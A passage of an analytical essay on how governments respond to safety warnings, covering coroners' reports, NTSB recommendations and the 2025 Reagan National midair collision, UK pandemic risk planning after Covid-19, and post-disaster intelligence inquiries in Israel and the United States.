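In England and Wales, a coroner who investigates a death and finds a continuing risk of further deaths must report it to someone with the power to reduce that risk. The recipient has 56 days to describe what it has done or will do, with a timetable, or to explain why it will do nothing. Under official guidance, coroners should identify the danger and let the recipient choose the remedy. British public inquiries have no comparable general right to an answer, so following up their recommendations is a separate problem.

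The most elaborate procedure applies to American nuclear weapons sites. The Department of Energy runs them, and an independent agency, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, advises on their safety. The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out the steps:

1. The board sends the Secretary of Energy a draft and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It publishes the final recommendation, and the Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part. The board can allow another 45.
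3. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the board either repeats or revises its advice. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and report them to Congress.
4. The Secretary has 90 days to write a plan for whatever he or she has accepted, and a year to carry it out. If the work takes longer, the Secretary must explain the delay to Congress.

Without extensions, these periods add up to 530 days, or about 17 months, for a recommendation that the Secretary accepts at once. That is far too slow for an urgent danger, so when the board finds an imminent or severe threat, it also sends its recommendation to the President, who decides.

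| Who warns | Who must answer | Deadline | Publication | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Secretary of Transportation | 90 days | Recommendation and reply online | None in the section |
| European air accident investigators | Anyone who receives a recommendation | 90 days | Recommendations in a public database | Left to each member state |
| Coroners in England and Wales | Whoever receives the report | 56 days, extendable | The Chief Coroner may publish report and reply | None, but the Chief Coroner now lists non-responders |
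| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Secretary of Energy | 45 days, extendable by 45 | Both in the Federal Register, unless classified | None in the section |

The two American laws require officials to give their reasons publicly. The coroners' system is closer to a simple duty to reply, because the Chief Coroner decides what to publish.

Even a detailed law can leave it unclear whether a recipient has refused. In 2019 the nuclear board recommended that the Savannah River Site in South Carolina prepare better for a large release of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle* (Leone, 2020) reports that the board feared the Department of Energy might have rejected this advice because most of the people at risk were the department's own employees and contractors. The department avoided a legal fight over whether the board's recommendations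 could cover these workers. A later recommendation, about nuclear safety rules, went through the full procedure, and the department's *Report to Congress* (2021) gave the Secretary's final decision and reasons. A recipient that avoids the word "reject" may also avoid having to give reasons, so the law should treat an unclear answer as a refusal.

### How often recipients act

According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the board issued 131 recommendations in 2025. That year it closed 67 recommendations after finding the recipient's action acceptable and 9 after finding it unacceptable. Recipients therefore did what the board wanted in 88% of those 76 cases.

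The FAA's record looks worse over a longer period. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined 25 years of aviation recommendations and found that nearly 25% of those addressed to the FAA had been either closed by the board as unacceptable or replaced with a new recommendation after another crash. Of the 187 still open, about a third had received a response that the board considered unacceptable.

These figures cover different recipients and periods, and the 88% also excludes every recommendation that is still open. Suppose an agency receives 100 recommendations, carries out 60, refuses 8 and keeps studying the other 32. Its success rate among closed cases is 60 out of 68, or 88%, although it has done only 60% of what the investigators asked. It can keep that rate high by leaving difficult recommendations open instead of refusing them. The NTSB says that closing a recommendation usually takes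 several years, so many are always open.

Coroners often cannot show that they received any reply. Georgia Richards and colleagues studied reports about deaths involving medicines from 2013 to 2022, which should have received 1,245 replies. The judiciary's website lacked 630 of them (51%), though some recipients may have sent replies that the Chief Coroner did not publish. A later study of 29 reports on maternal deaths found published replies to only 38%.

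The replies that do appear often promise training, new guidance or a review, and the coroner has no power to check whether the work was done. In 2021 a coroner investigating the death of Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old Londoner with asthma, reported that national limits on fine particles in the air were far above the World Health Organization's guideline. The government replied that it would consult on new targets. In 2023 it adopted the guideline figure the coroner had cited, but as a target for 2040, and the World Health Organization had already halved its guideline. This would count as a success in a tally of replies. The government did answer the warning, and its answer led to a real change, but nobody will be able to judge that change for many years.

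### Why acceptance rates flatter

Investigators know roughly what a recipient will agree to. Judging them by the share of their recommendations that recipients accept gives them a reason to ask for what is cheap or already planned, or to ask an agency to "evaluate" a measure instead of adopting it. A meeting paper from ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, notes that recommendations are not enforceable in themselves and depend on strong evidence and persuasive analysis, and that recipients may fear spending heavily on a correction that achieves little. An investigator who wants results will take that fear into account.

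Easy recommendations can still be valuable. After a seaplane crash near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killed ten people in 2022, the NTSB asked for clearer maintenance instructions for a component that had come apart in flight. The manufacturer rewrote its manual and warned operators about unapproved seals, and in April 2026 the board closed three recommendations as successes. But each counts as much in the statistics as a recommendation that every aircraft in busy airspace carry new equipment. A better measure would weight recommendations by the harm they could prevent, or at least count separately the ones investigators consider most important.

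### The route beside runway 33

On the evening of 29 January 2025, American Airlines flight 5342 was about to land on runway 33 at Reagan National Airport. An Army Black Hawk was flying south along the Potomac on Helicopter Route 4, which passed under the approach to that runway. The route's ceiling was 200 feet. A helicopter at that height along the eastern shore would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach, or less if it strayed towards the middle of the river.

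In practice, the system relied on helicopter pilots to see airliners and avoid them. The Black Hawk's instructor twice told the controller that he had the airliner in sight before the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

The table traces the warnings that preceded the collision. Its sources are The Air Current, an aviation news service, and Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the NTSB chairwoman's testimony to Congress on the investigators' analysis. ADS-B Out equipment broadcasts an aircraft's position, and ADS-B In shows pilots nearby aircraft.

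| Date | Warning or request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| From 2008 | The NTSB urges the FAA to require ADS-B In. | The FAA requires only ADS-B Out. |
| 2013 | A military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collide close to the site of the later accident. A group of tower controllers proposes moving or removing that part of Route 4, and repeats the idea in later years. | The route stays, and members of the group recall little explanation. |
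| Before 2025 | The same group asks the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. | The FAA refuses, because hotspots are for movements on the ground. |
| 2021 | After a collision in Alaska, the NTSB recommends ADS-B In for commuter and on-demand flights. | The FAA prefers voluntary adoption. It refuses in 2023 and again in November 2024. |
| 2023 | The regional approach control centre asks for fewer arrivals per hour. | The request goes no higher because it is "too political". |

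The FAA also had radar records from January 2018 to February 2025 that showed 4,067 occasions on which a helicopter on Route 1 or Route 4 and an aeroplane came within 1,000 feet of each other, including 348 on which they came within 500 feet. A separate system designed to find risky events counted an average of 390 occasions a month when the two kinds of aircraft were within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. It produced 874 reports for closer review between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers, who mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none of them as a near mid-air collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls in the same period.

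Bryan Bedford, who now heads the FAA, told senators that the problem had not been a lack of data. "It was a failure to translate that data into action", he said, according to AIN's *FAA Progresses on NTSB Recs in Midair Investigation, but Much To Do* (2026). He is right, but his statement combines two failures. Nobody had used the radar records to look for this danger before the collision, so most of the data never became a warning. The data could even seem reassuring, since thousands of close encounters had ended safely. The controllers' proposal, however, was a full warning. The people who knew the airspace best had identified the place, the danger and a remedy.

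### Whether an answer would have helped

If the FAA had been required to answer its controllers in writing, an official would have had to explain why Route 4 should stay. That might have been hard, because the agency could not document any of the annual reviews its rules required for the Washington helicopter chart. Writing the explanation would probably have led the official to calculate the 75-foot vertical gap between the helicopter route and the landing path.

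The hotspot request shows that a reply alone would not have been enough. The FAA gave the controllers a reason that may have been correct as a matter of chart terminology, but it had nothing to do with whether pilots needed to know about the danger.

The FAA was legally required to answer the NTSB about ADS-B In, but the correspondence was still very slow. When the NTSB objected to the FAA's first answer in 2022, the FAA took almost a year and a half to respond, and then wrote that its existing requirements "adequately address the needs of aviation safety". Its last refusal came less than three months before the collision.

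The 2021 recommendation covered commuter and on-demand flights, so accepting it would not by itself have saved flight 5342, a scheduled airline flight. The wider requirement the NTSB had wanted since 2008 might well have saved it. The jet's crew received the alert "Traffic, traffic" about 19 seconds before impact. In the investigators' simulation, an ADS-B system gave its first alert 59 seconds before impact and included the helicopter's direction, distance and relative height.

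### Findings and changes

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's decisions first in its statement of probable cause. The agency had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed its routes and data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The air traffic system also relied too heavily on pilots seeing each other. The board's other causes were the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the jet, the tower's workload, and the Army's failure to tell pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be. It listed the FAA's failure to adopt earlier recommendations, including one on ADS-B In, as a contributing factor.

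On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urgently recommended closing part of Route 4 whenever runway 33 was in use for landings. Three days later the FAA removed that stretch from its charts, and the NTSB recorded that the FAA had exceeded the recommendation. In the statistics, this is an excellent result. The controllers' similar proposal from about twelve years earlier is not included, because no database counts their proposals.

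The 50 later recommendations have moved more slowly. The board published the FAA's replies on 18 May 2026, the last day of the 90-day period. In many of them, the FAA said it was "reviewing" or "evaluating" a measure. It promised its next full update by 31 May 2027. The FAA said it had fully addressed seven recommendations and expected to complete more than half by the end of 2027. On 19 May, Senator Tammy Duckworth pointed out that the NTSB had signed off on only two.

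The FAA had gone further than the board asked in at least one respect. In March 2026 it stopped letting helicopters and aeroplanes rely on visual separation in the busiest controlled airspace, so controllers there must now keep them apart by set distances on radar. Bedford argued that this was more effective than the chart changes the board had recommended. In July, Homendy wrote that the country was "no closer" to addressing many of the serious safety gaps (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026).

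Only Congress could override the FAA's position on ADS-B In. The Senate passed its bill without opposition in December 2025, and the House passed a different one by 396 votes to 10 in April 2026, according to *When ROTOR Meets ALERT*, an article from the aviation trade association AEA. The NTSB's opinion influenced the House version. In February, NTSB (2026) told lawmakers that the House bill as introduced would leave out many of its recommendations, and a month later it said a revised text would address them.

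On 7 December 2026, leaders of four congressional committees announced a compromise that would require ADS-B In by 2031 (Blair, 2026, *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan aviation safety deal*). The requirement would cover military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace, except on special high-security missions, and Congress expected to vote within days (Newsday, 2026, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*). If airlines and the armed forces meet the deadline, they will have the equipment in place 23 years after the NTSB began asking for it.

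### Objections to a duty to respond

A duty to respond does not guarantee action. An agency can meet its deadline by promising to evaluate a measure, and the FAA's replies of May 2026 contain many such promises. But even these vague replies let victims' families, senators and journalists see which recommendations the agency had avoided, which nobody could do with the controllers' proposals. A legislature could discourage vague replies by setting a deadline for every round of correspondence, not only the first, and by requiring any promise to evaluate a measure to include a date for the decision.

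Cost is a better reason for refusing. The NTSB does not have to show that a recommendation is worth its cost, while the FAA normally has to weigh costs and benefits before it imposes a major rule. Equipping a national fleet is expensive, and an agency that accepted every recommendation would waste money that could save more lives elsewhere. This justifies letting agencies refuse, but not letting them refuse without detailed reasons. The cost-loss rule suggests that a useful refusal should state what the measure would cost, what loss it would avoid, and how likely that loss is. Investigators could challenge those figures more easily than a general statement that existing rules are adequate.

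The argument against giving investigators the power to order changes is stronger. The NTSB could blame the FAA so plainly partly because the NTSB had not designed the airspace. If it could order changes, it would sooner or later have to investigate an accident that its own order had helped to cause. Regulators might also stop looking for dangers themselves and wait for instructions. And the recipient of a recommendation sometimes has a better idea, as the FAA may have had with visual separation.

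Keeping the two roles apart means that someone else has to settle disagreements. For ADS-B In that was Congress, which did not reach a deal until almost two years after a disaster. The nuclear board's law is better designed in this respect, because it sends the most urgent disputes to one person, the President, who can decide them. The President is too busy to settle disputes about cockpit displays, but a minister who does not run the agency concerned could settle them by a set deadline.

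The figures on replies and closures cannot show whether the duty to reply itself makes recipients act. That would require a comparison with similar recommendations that carried no duty, and organisations that reply promptly may be the ones that already intended to act. The case for the duty rests more on how little work it adds. A considered reply takes days or weeks of staff time, most of it spent thinking about the danger, which the agency should be doing anyway.

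Officials also owe an answer only to the people the law names. Accident investigators usually arrive after somebody has died, while controllers, nurses and engineers see the danger earlier but seldom have a right to an answer. Laws on reporting AI incidents have a similar gap, since they mostly require companies to report but do not require authorities to reply. Managers could not answer every warning, as with the devil's advocate unit's memos, but an agency could let each recognised safety group, such as the tower's helicopter group, make one or two formal proposals a year. Someone above the managers responsible for the route would have to answer, and the answer would have to address the danger. An official could still refuse to print hotspots on a chart, but would have to explain how else pilots would learn where near misses were happening.

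## Linking forecasts of risk to plans and budgets

A duty to respond deals with one warning at a time, but officials receive much strategic warning as a ranked list of all serious risks. The British government has kept such a list since 2005, and pandemic influenza was at the top until just before Covid-19. Ministers accepted the ranking, but when a pandemic came in 2020, the country still had no system for mass testing, no workable plan for quarantine and too little spare capacity in its hospitals and care homes.

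### Scanning and listing

Horizon scanners look for dangers that nobody has listed yet. According to BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters*, they monitor political, economic, social, technological, environmental and security developments and pass early signs to the people who might be affected. British officials, for example, now have a Biothreats Radar that collects public reports of biological incidents around the world.

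A risk register covers dangers that people can already describe and compares them on one scale. The full British register, the National Security Risk Assessment, is classified. Since 2008 the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, has published a shorter version, the National Risk Register. The table shows how one entry moves through the process, based on the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

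| Step | What officials do | The pandemic entry |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Consult experts inside and outside government | "Disease X", an unknown pathogen |
| Assign | Give the risk to a lead department, the one that handles the subject day to day | Department of Health and Social Care |
| Describe | Write a "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible version without highly unlikely extremes | Half the population falls ill |
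| Score likelihood | Pick one of five bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%, for the next five years (two for deliberate attacks) | Band 4: 5–25% |
| Score impact | Rate the most severe effects from 1 to 5, looking at seven areas such as human welfare and the economy | 5: catastrophic |
| Derive planning assumptions | Work out which consequences to prepare for, and on what scale | Years of extra demand on health and social care; long staff absences |

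Panels of outside experts challenge the drafts. According to guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), every risk gets a reasonable worst case so that officials do not compare the best case for one danger with the worst case for another. Many emergencies share consequences such as mass illness or loss of power, so one set of planning assumptions can cover several. The government then checks its capabilities against those assumptions.

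The likelihood score for a pandemic is easy to reproduce. In 2018 officials told Matt Hancock, the new health secretary, that the chance of a pandemic was 3% in any year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. The chance of at least one pandemic in five years is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, which falls in band 4.

### Why the top risk did not produce readiness

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, traced part of the failure to how officials assessed risk. In the worst cases in their 2019 assessment, an influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people in the United Kingdom and an outbreak of a new disease would kill 200. Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people there by June 2023.

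The smaller scenario was based entirely on SARS, a coronavirus that spread to many countries in 2002–03 but infected only one person in Britain. In 2013 an expert committee had said that a new outbreak of this kind was likely but that "beyond that no estimate of likelihood or impact" was possible. The health department nevertheless used SARS to produce a casualty figure, so planners saw a small outbreak even though the experts had said they could not estimate its impact. Successive assessments also stated that the department had a national plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for this plan, never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

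Hallett correctly concludes that Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic, but the failure was less a matter of bad luck than this suggests. The influenza scenario Britain planned for was much worse than Covid-19, so a country ready for it would have had many of the hospital beds, care workers and protective supplies it needed in 2020.

Planners had also come to treat the worst case as unavoidable. The scenario reasonably left out countermeasures because their effect was hard to predict. But this omission led officials to plan for handling mass illness and death, with little thought about stopping the spread. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that departments were inconsistent in using the assessment for prevention. He raised the problem twice more in 2014.

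Officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in February 2016. Exercise Alice produced twelve actions, including a paper on South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its own MERS outbreak the year before. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody wrote the paper. Meanwhile, South Korea built a network of public and private laboratories that let it expand testing quickly in January 2020.

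### What happened after Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. It produced 22 detailed lessons and the conclusion that British plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

In February 2017, a committee of ministers under Prime Minister Theresa May discussed pandemic influenza. The ministers agreed to consider more radical ways of controlling transmission and to plan for several scenarios, but nobody at the meeting mentioned the exercise's main conclusion. They set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out the work. Its work plan left out both the radical measures and the extra scenarios.

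In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning, wrote that there was "a lack of resource committed to the programme". Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that learning of the board had reassured him because it was "a resourced structure to make it happen". The ministers' committee did not meet after February 2017, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were incomplete.

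The immediate reason was Brexit. From late 2018 the government moved emergency planners to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, argued that this had made Britain "match fit" for Covid-19, since the government had recruited some 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. The operation also improved the government's knowledge of supply chains and its stocks of critical medicines. But the board had already fallen behind, and Hallett found that it would have missed its deadline even without Brexit. Officials had put other work aside for at least 32 emergencies since 2009. Moving staff to the most immediate crisis is often sensible, but it meant that nobody's time was reserved for the country's highest-ranked risk.

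### What a rank should be worth

Spending did not follow the ranking either. One cheap preparation for a pandemic is a "hibernated" study, which scientists design in advance and start when a new disease appears. Between 2009 and January 2020 the government committed about £3.8 million to nine contracts for these studies. That is roughly £380,000 a year, while the health department's research institute spends more than £1 billion a year.

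The cost-loss rule suggests how much more might have been justified. If keeping a basic testing and tracing system ready cost £100 million a year (an invented figure) and the annual chance of a pandemic were 3%, the system would pay for itself if it saved £3.3 billion per pandemic. If only one pandemic in three were serious enough to need it, it would have to save £10 billion each time it was needed. The system England improvised in 2020 had a budget of £37 billion for its first two years. Hallett believes investing beforehand would plainly have been worthwhile, and on figures like these she is probably right.

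She also accepts that preparation has limits. Two of her expert witnesses said it would be unreasonable to expect the United Kingdom to be fully prepared for an epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen. Hammond said her staff lacked the capacity to write many pandemic scenarios. That is a fair point, but it again raises the question of why so few people were working on the top risk.

### The government's response

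Hallett made ten recommendations in July 2024. She wanted the government to stop relying on a single worst case for each risk, to abolish the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole country, and to create an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness. She called this last recommendation the most important, but ministers declined to adopt it (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*).

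In the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), the government explained that it kept lead departments because they have the expertise and know the people in their sectors. But the Cabinet Office now jointly leads planning for each whole-system emergency and has written a plan for each catastrophic risk, with rough thresholds for taking charge. Panels of outside experts, rather than a statutory body, will examine the plans for one major risk at a time.

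A year later, the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reported on progress.

| Commitment | Timetable in July 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic strategy | Autumn 2025 | Published in March 2026 |
| Written expectations for lead departments | End of 2025 | Due in autumn 2026 |
| Expert panels | At work from April 2026 | Pilot completed; full programme not yet launched |
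| Report on Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic rehearsal held in autumn 2025 | Within about 12 months | Due in winter 2026 |
| Review of the risk-assessment method | To start in late 2025 | Under way; changes from 2027 |

Most of these delays are modest, and some of the work is substantial. Pegasus was the largest pandemic exercise the country has held. The pandemic scenario now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. In 2026, for the first time, a red team challenged the government's assessment of all 23 of its emergency capabilities. But that assessment is internal, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gaps are or whether anyone has paid to close them.

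Using several scenarios for each risk is the change that matters most for the register, and it is also the slowest. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended this to the government in September 2021, so if the change comes in 2027, it will have taken about six years. Inquiries' recommendations often fade over such periods.

### Singapore and the United States

Singapore began its Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme in 2004, the year after SARS killed 33 people there. The programme gives analysts in different ministries shared software for searching large amounts of text for early signs of trouble. A separate Centre for Strategic Futures, now in the Prime Minister's Office, studies longer-term possibilities.

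It is hard to trace any particular spending to the scanners. Singapore's most visible investment before Covid-19 was a 330-bed National Centre for Infectious Diseases, which opened in 2019, but the government also had its experience of SARS to learn from. Scanning did not prevent a serious oversight in the crowded dormitories for migrant workers, where the virus spread rapidly in April 2020. The government later acknowledged that it could have handled the dormitories better. In both Singapore and South Korea, the clearest examples of spending came in response to an outbreak rather than a forecast.

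In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA to assess threats that could set back human civilisation over the next 30 years. They must then add a strategy for protecting civilians to federal emergency plans and test it in an exercise. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, carried out the first assessment, which covered AI, asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It appeared in October 2024, about ten months late. The Act appropriated no money, and its effect on spending is hard to detect.

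### AI on the British register

The register published in July 2026 contains 95 risks, seven of them new. Four of these seven involve digital systems: a widespread technology failure, disruption to data infrastructure, and cyber attacks on data infrastructure and on water supplies. AI appears mainly as something that worsens other risks, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

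The UK government classes AI itself as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure like climate change, and covers it in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026) replied for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence* that all risks were under review and that the existing register referred to AI as a chronic risk. None of the seven risks added that July is a loss-of-control scenario.

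AI can reasonably be classified as a chronic risk because it affects fraud, employment, elections and warfare, and no single scenario could represent all of that. Departments must also show how chronic risks such as AI could worsen each acute risk they are responsible for. But the government gives each acute risk a worst case, a likelihood score and planning assumptions, and it assesses chronic risks by a different method. An AI system that its operators could not shut down would be a sudden emergency, and somebody would need to have decided beforehand who takes charge and which computers to disconnect. The only commitment in the 2026 progress report on AI as a long-term challenge is to "continue to explore the challenges".

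The history of the SARS scenario shows the danger of planning without an entry for the severe version of a risk. Officials could include loss of control in the register even if they think it very unlikely, because the register has a band for risks below 0.2%. If they think it too poorly understood to score, they could write a scenario and mark its likelihood as unknown.

### Repairing the link

A single score can hide a lot of uncertainty, since two risks in band 4 may differ fivefold in likelihood. The 2018 briefing to Hancock also misleadingly paired the 3% chance of any pandemic, including mild ones, with the worst-case toll of 750,000 deaths. Even the 1918 pandemic killed far fewer people in Britain, 228,000. Officials could give a range for each risk and separate likelihoods for its mild and severe versions.

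The short time windows make rare disasters rank lower. A catastrophe with a 1-in-3,000 chance each year has a 1% chance over thirty years but only a 0.17% chance over five, which puts it in the lowest band. Until 2019 Britain had a separate security assessment that looked twenty years ahead. The Royal Academy of Engineering wanted priorities to depend on impact and preparedness instead of likelihood, and Hallett agreed that likelihood should count for less. Lengthening the window seems a better remedy, because a government that pays little attention to likelihood will struggle to choose between catastrophes.

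Each risk needs an owner, and each action planned against it needs a named official, a date and a budget. The health department owned the pandemic risk throughout but still left the actions from Exercise Alice unassigned. Hallett proposes that governments report to their legislatures at least every three years on what it would cost to reduce each major risk and what it would cost to accept it. The Treasury could then either fund the plan or have a minister sign a statement accepting the risk. Nobody would be forced to spend money, but somebody would have to defend a decision to neglect a top-ranked risk.

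Outside auditors could check whether the plans are real. The government has promised to publish its expert panels' conclusions and the action it takes, subject to secrecy rules, but has set no deadline for acting. The Cabinet Office helps to write the plans and also commissions the panels, so they will be less independent than the body Hallett wanted. The panels will work from documents and interviews with officials. In 2019 those documents would have included an assurance that Britain had a plan for SARS, so panels should first ask to see the plan itself.

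## Keeping reforms alive after an inquiry

Many of the reforms described so far came from inquiries. Israel set up its devil's advocate unit after the Agranat Commission, and the United States created a Director of National Intelligence after the 9/11 Commission. But an inquiry usually closes soon after it reports, and the government that failed, or its successor, has to carry out the recommendations. Governments ignore many of them and abandon others within a few years, so later inquiries often propose the same reforms again.

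### Why reforms follow disasters

An inquiry establishes what happened, identifies who was responsible and recommends changes. It can often read secret files and compel witnesses to testify, which outside critics cannot do. It also reports while people still remember the disaster and after the officials who would normally defend the old arrangements have lost much of their credibility.

Inquiries often repeat old recommendations. A study from Harvard's Belfer Center found that reviews of American intelligence kept making the same four proposals: centralise the agencies, give their head more authority, improve analysis and improve oversight by Congress. In *September 11 and the Imperative of Reform* (2002), Senator Richard Shelby wrote that the road to reform was "littered with the carcasses of forgotten studies and ignored reports".

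Agencies sometimes reform without a disaster. Well before September 2001, the CIA had created a counterterrorism centre, which brought together officers from several agencies, and then a unit devoted to Osama bin Laden. Responsible Statecraft (2021) cites these changes as proof that reform does not need outside pressure. That may be true of changes a director can make inside his own agency, but a reform that moves power from one agency to another needs support from someone above both.

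### Who should assess threats to Israel

In Israel, military intelligence has always given the government its main assessments, including on political questions. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) describes five official bodies that considered whether it should have this role.

| Body | Occasion | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Yadin-Sherf commission, 1963 | Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion's departure, after earlier intelligence failures | Strengthen the Foreign Ministry's research department and give the prime minister an intelligence adviser |
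| Agranat Commission, 1973–74 | The Yom Kippur War | Appoint an adviser from outside the army, give political analysis to the Foreign Ministry, limit military intelligence to military subjects, and create an analysis unit in Mossad, the foreign intelligence agency |
| Parliamentary team, 2003–04 | Intelligence on Iraq and Libya | Make Mossad responsible for strategic and political intelligence |
| Meridor Committee, 2006 | A review of Israel's security doctrine | Create an intelligence staff beside the prime minister and cabinet |
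| Winograd Commission | The 2006 Lebanon war | Improve military intelligence's strategic analysis for as long as nobody else can take over the job |

Ben-Gurion's successor, Levi Eshkol, left most of the 1963 recommendations undone. After 1974 Mossad got its analysis unit, and the Foreign Ministry's research briefly became stronger, but military intelligence kept the leading role. Roll attributes this to inertia, politicians' lack of interest and opposition from military intelligence.

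Zvi Zamir, who led Mossad in 1973 and had warned of the war, gave a more specific account of what happened afterwards. He said Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin's foreign and defence ministers, Yigal Allon and Shimon Peres, did not want Rabin to gain more authority over intelligence, and Rabin did not want to quarrel over something that seemed minor. Zamir was not neutral, since the reforms would have strengthened his old agency, but his account fits the reforms that survived. The devil's advocate unit and Mossad's analysis unit each added another opinion without taking the main job away from anyone. The Winograd Commission, the last of the five, settled for asking military intelligence to do that job better.

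There are reasonable arguments for keeping the job of national assessment in military intelligence. Most of the urgent threats to Israel are military, and moving the work to a civilian agency would be expensive. Shmuel Even, who once led the devil's advocate unit, and Amos Granit concluded in 2009 that military intelligence should remain the national assessor.

It is also doubtful that the Agranat reforms would have prevented the surprise of 2023. The Shin Bet shared responsibility for assessing Gaza and misread Hamas too. Israel's political leaders believed that Hamas was deterred, and Roll thinks much of this belief began with them. He asks for a thorough re-examination of the question but does not say military intelligence should lose the job. Several commissions gave similar advice, which is some evidence for it, but less than it seems, because later commissions could read the earlier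 reports.

### The dispute over an inquiry into 7 October

The Agranat Commission published its first findings less than six months after the Yom Kippur War began. More than three years after the attack of 7 October 2023, Israel had no state commission of inquiry. The president of the Supreme Court appoints the members of such a commission, which can summon witnesses and make recommendations about individuals, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset advances bill to establish state commission of inquiry into Oct. 7* (2026). Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister during the attack, opposed letting judicial officials oversee the investigation.

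His coalition proposed a six-member committee instead. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, would try to appoint it with the support of 80 of its 120 members, but the committee could operate with as few as three members (The Jerusalem Post, *Gov’t to High Court*). The bill passed its first reading in July 2026 while the opposition boycotted the vote (Ettinger, 2026, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*). Later that month the government told the High Court that the Knesset had run out of time to finish the bill (Bandel, 2026, *Government tells High Court it ‘didn’t have time’ to pass October 7*).

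The court was considering petitions for a state commission. At a hearing in April, several judges suggested leaving the question to voters, and one said the public might accept a commission more readily if the next government created it. In September the court postponed its decision until after the election and told the government to report by 15 January 2027, according to Ynet.

The election on 27 October gave supporters of a state commission enough votes to advance their own bill. It passed a preliminary reading by 65 to 50 on 25 November (The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026)). A five-member commission would examine events from August 2014 to January 2026 on a budget of seven million shekels and publish an interim report within a year. The bill needed three more readings. On 4 December Netanyahu said he would accept a state commission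 under a judge agreed by both sides, as part of a proposed unity government (The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu offers further concessions in exchange for unity government agreement*).

Even if the bill passes quickly, the interim report may not appear until late 2027, four years after the attack. Meanwhile the army and the Shin Bet have investigated themselves. They can find many of their own mistakes, but an agency is unlikely to recommend that someone else take over its work, and it has no authority to judge ministers. The dispute over appointments is still serious, because a commission that half the country distrusts would find it harder to win lasting support for its reforms. Agreeing on a judge might therefore be worth some delay.

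### American proposals before September 2001

The political scientist Amy Zegart counted 12 unclassified studies from 1991 to 2001 that together made 340 recommendations for reforming US intelligence. Her book *Spying Blind* (2007) reports what had become of them by the September 11 attacks.

| Result | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 35 | 10% |
| Partly implemented | 30 | 9% |
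| Implemented to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

Several of the 35 successes were only recommendations to study a problem further. Zegart wrote in her blog post *9/11* (2007) that most of them were.

She acknowledges that some of the recommendations look short-sighted today, and that governments sometimes appoint commissions to deflect blame or delay action. The count has other weaknesses. About 84% of the recommendations concerned the same four problems: staffing and information sharing, coordination, priorities, and human intelligence. If six studies recommended much the same change and the government refused it, that refusal may appear in the table as six failures. Some proposals were also very recent. The Hart-Rudman Commission published its final report only about seven months before the attacks.

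In *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?*, Joshua Rovner and Austin Long argued that Zegart, in an earlier article, favoured centralisation whatever the circumstances and assumed without justification that new dangers required reorganisation. They also thought the agencies had given accurate strategic warning of terrorism. This is a fair challenge to the claim that reform would have stopped the attacks, but it does not change the finding that the government acted on few of the proposals it received.

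One of the failures shows how little a director's order could achieve. In the late 1990s George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence, announced that officers would have to serve in another agency before promotion to the senior ranks. According to *Spying Blind*, every agency ignored him, including the CIA, which he ran. In 2004 Congress told the new Director of National Intelligence to require such service for promotion to certain posts, and it later became a normal requirement for senior officers.

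### What Congress did after the 9/11 Commission

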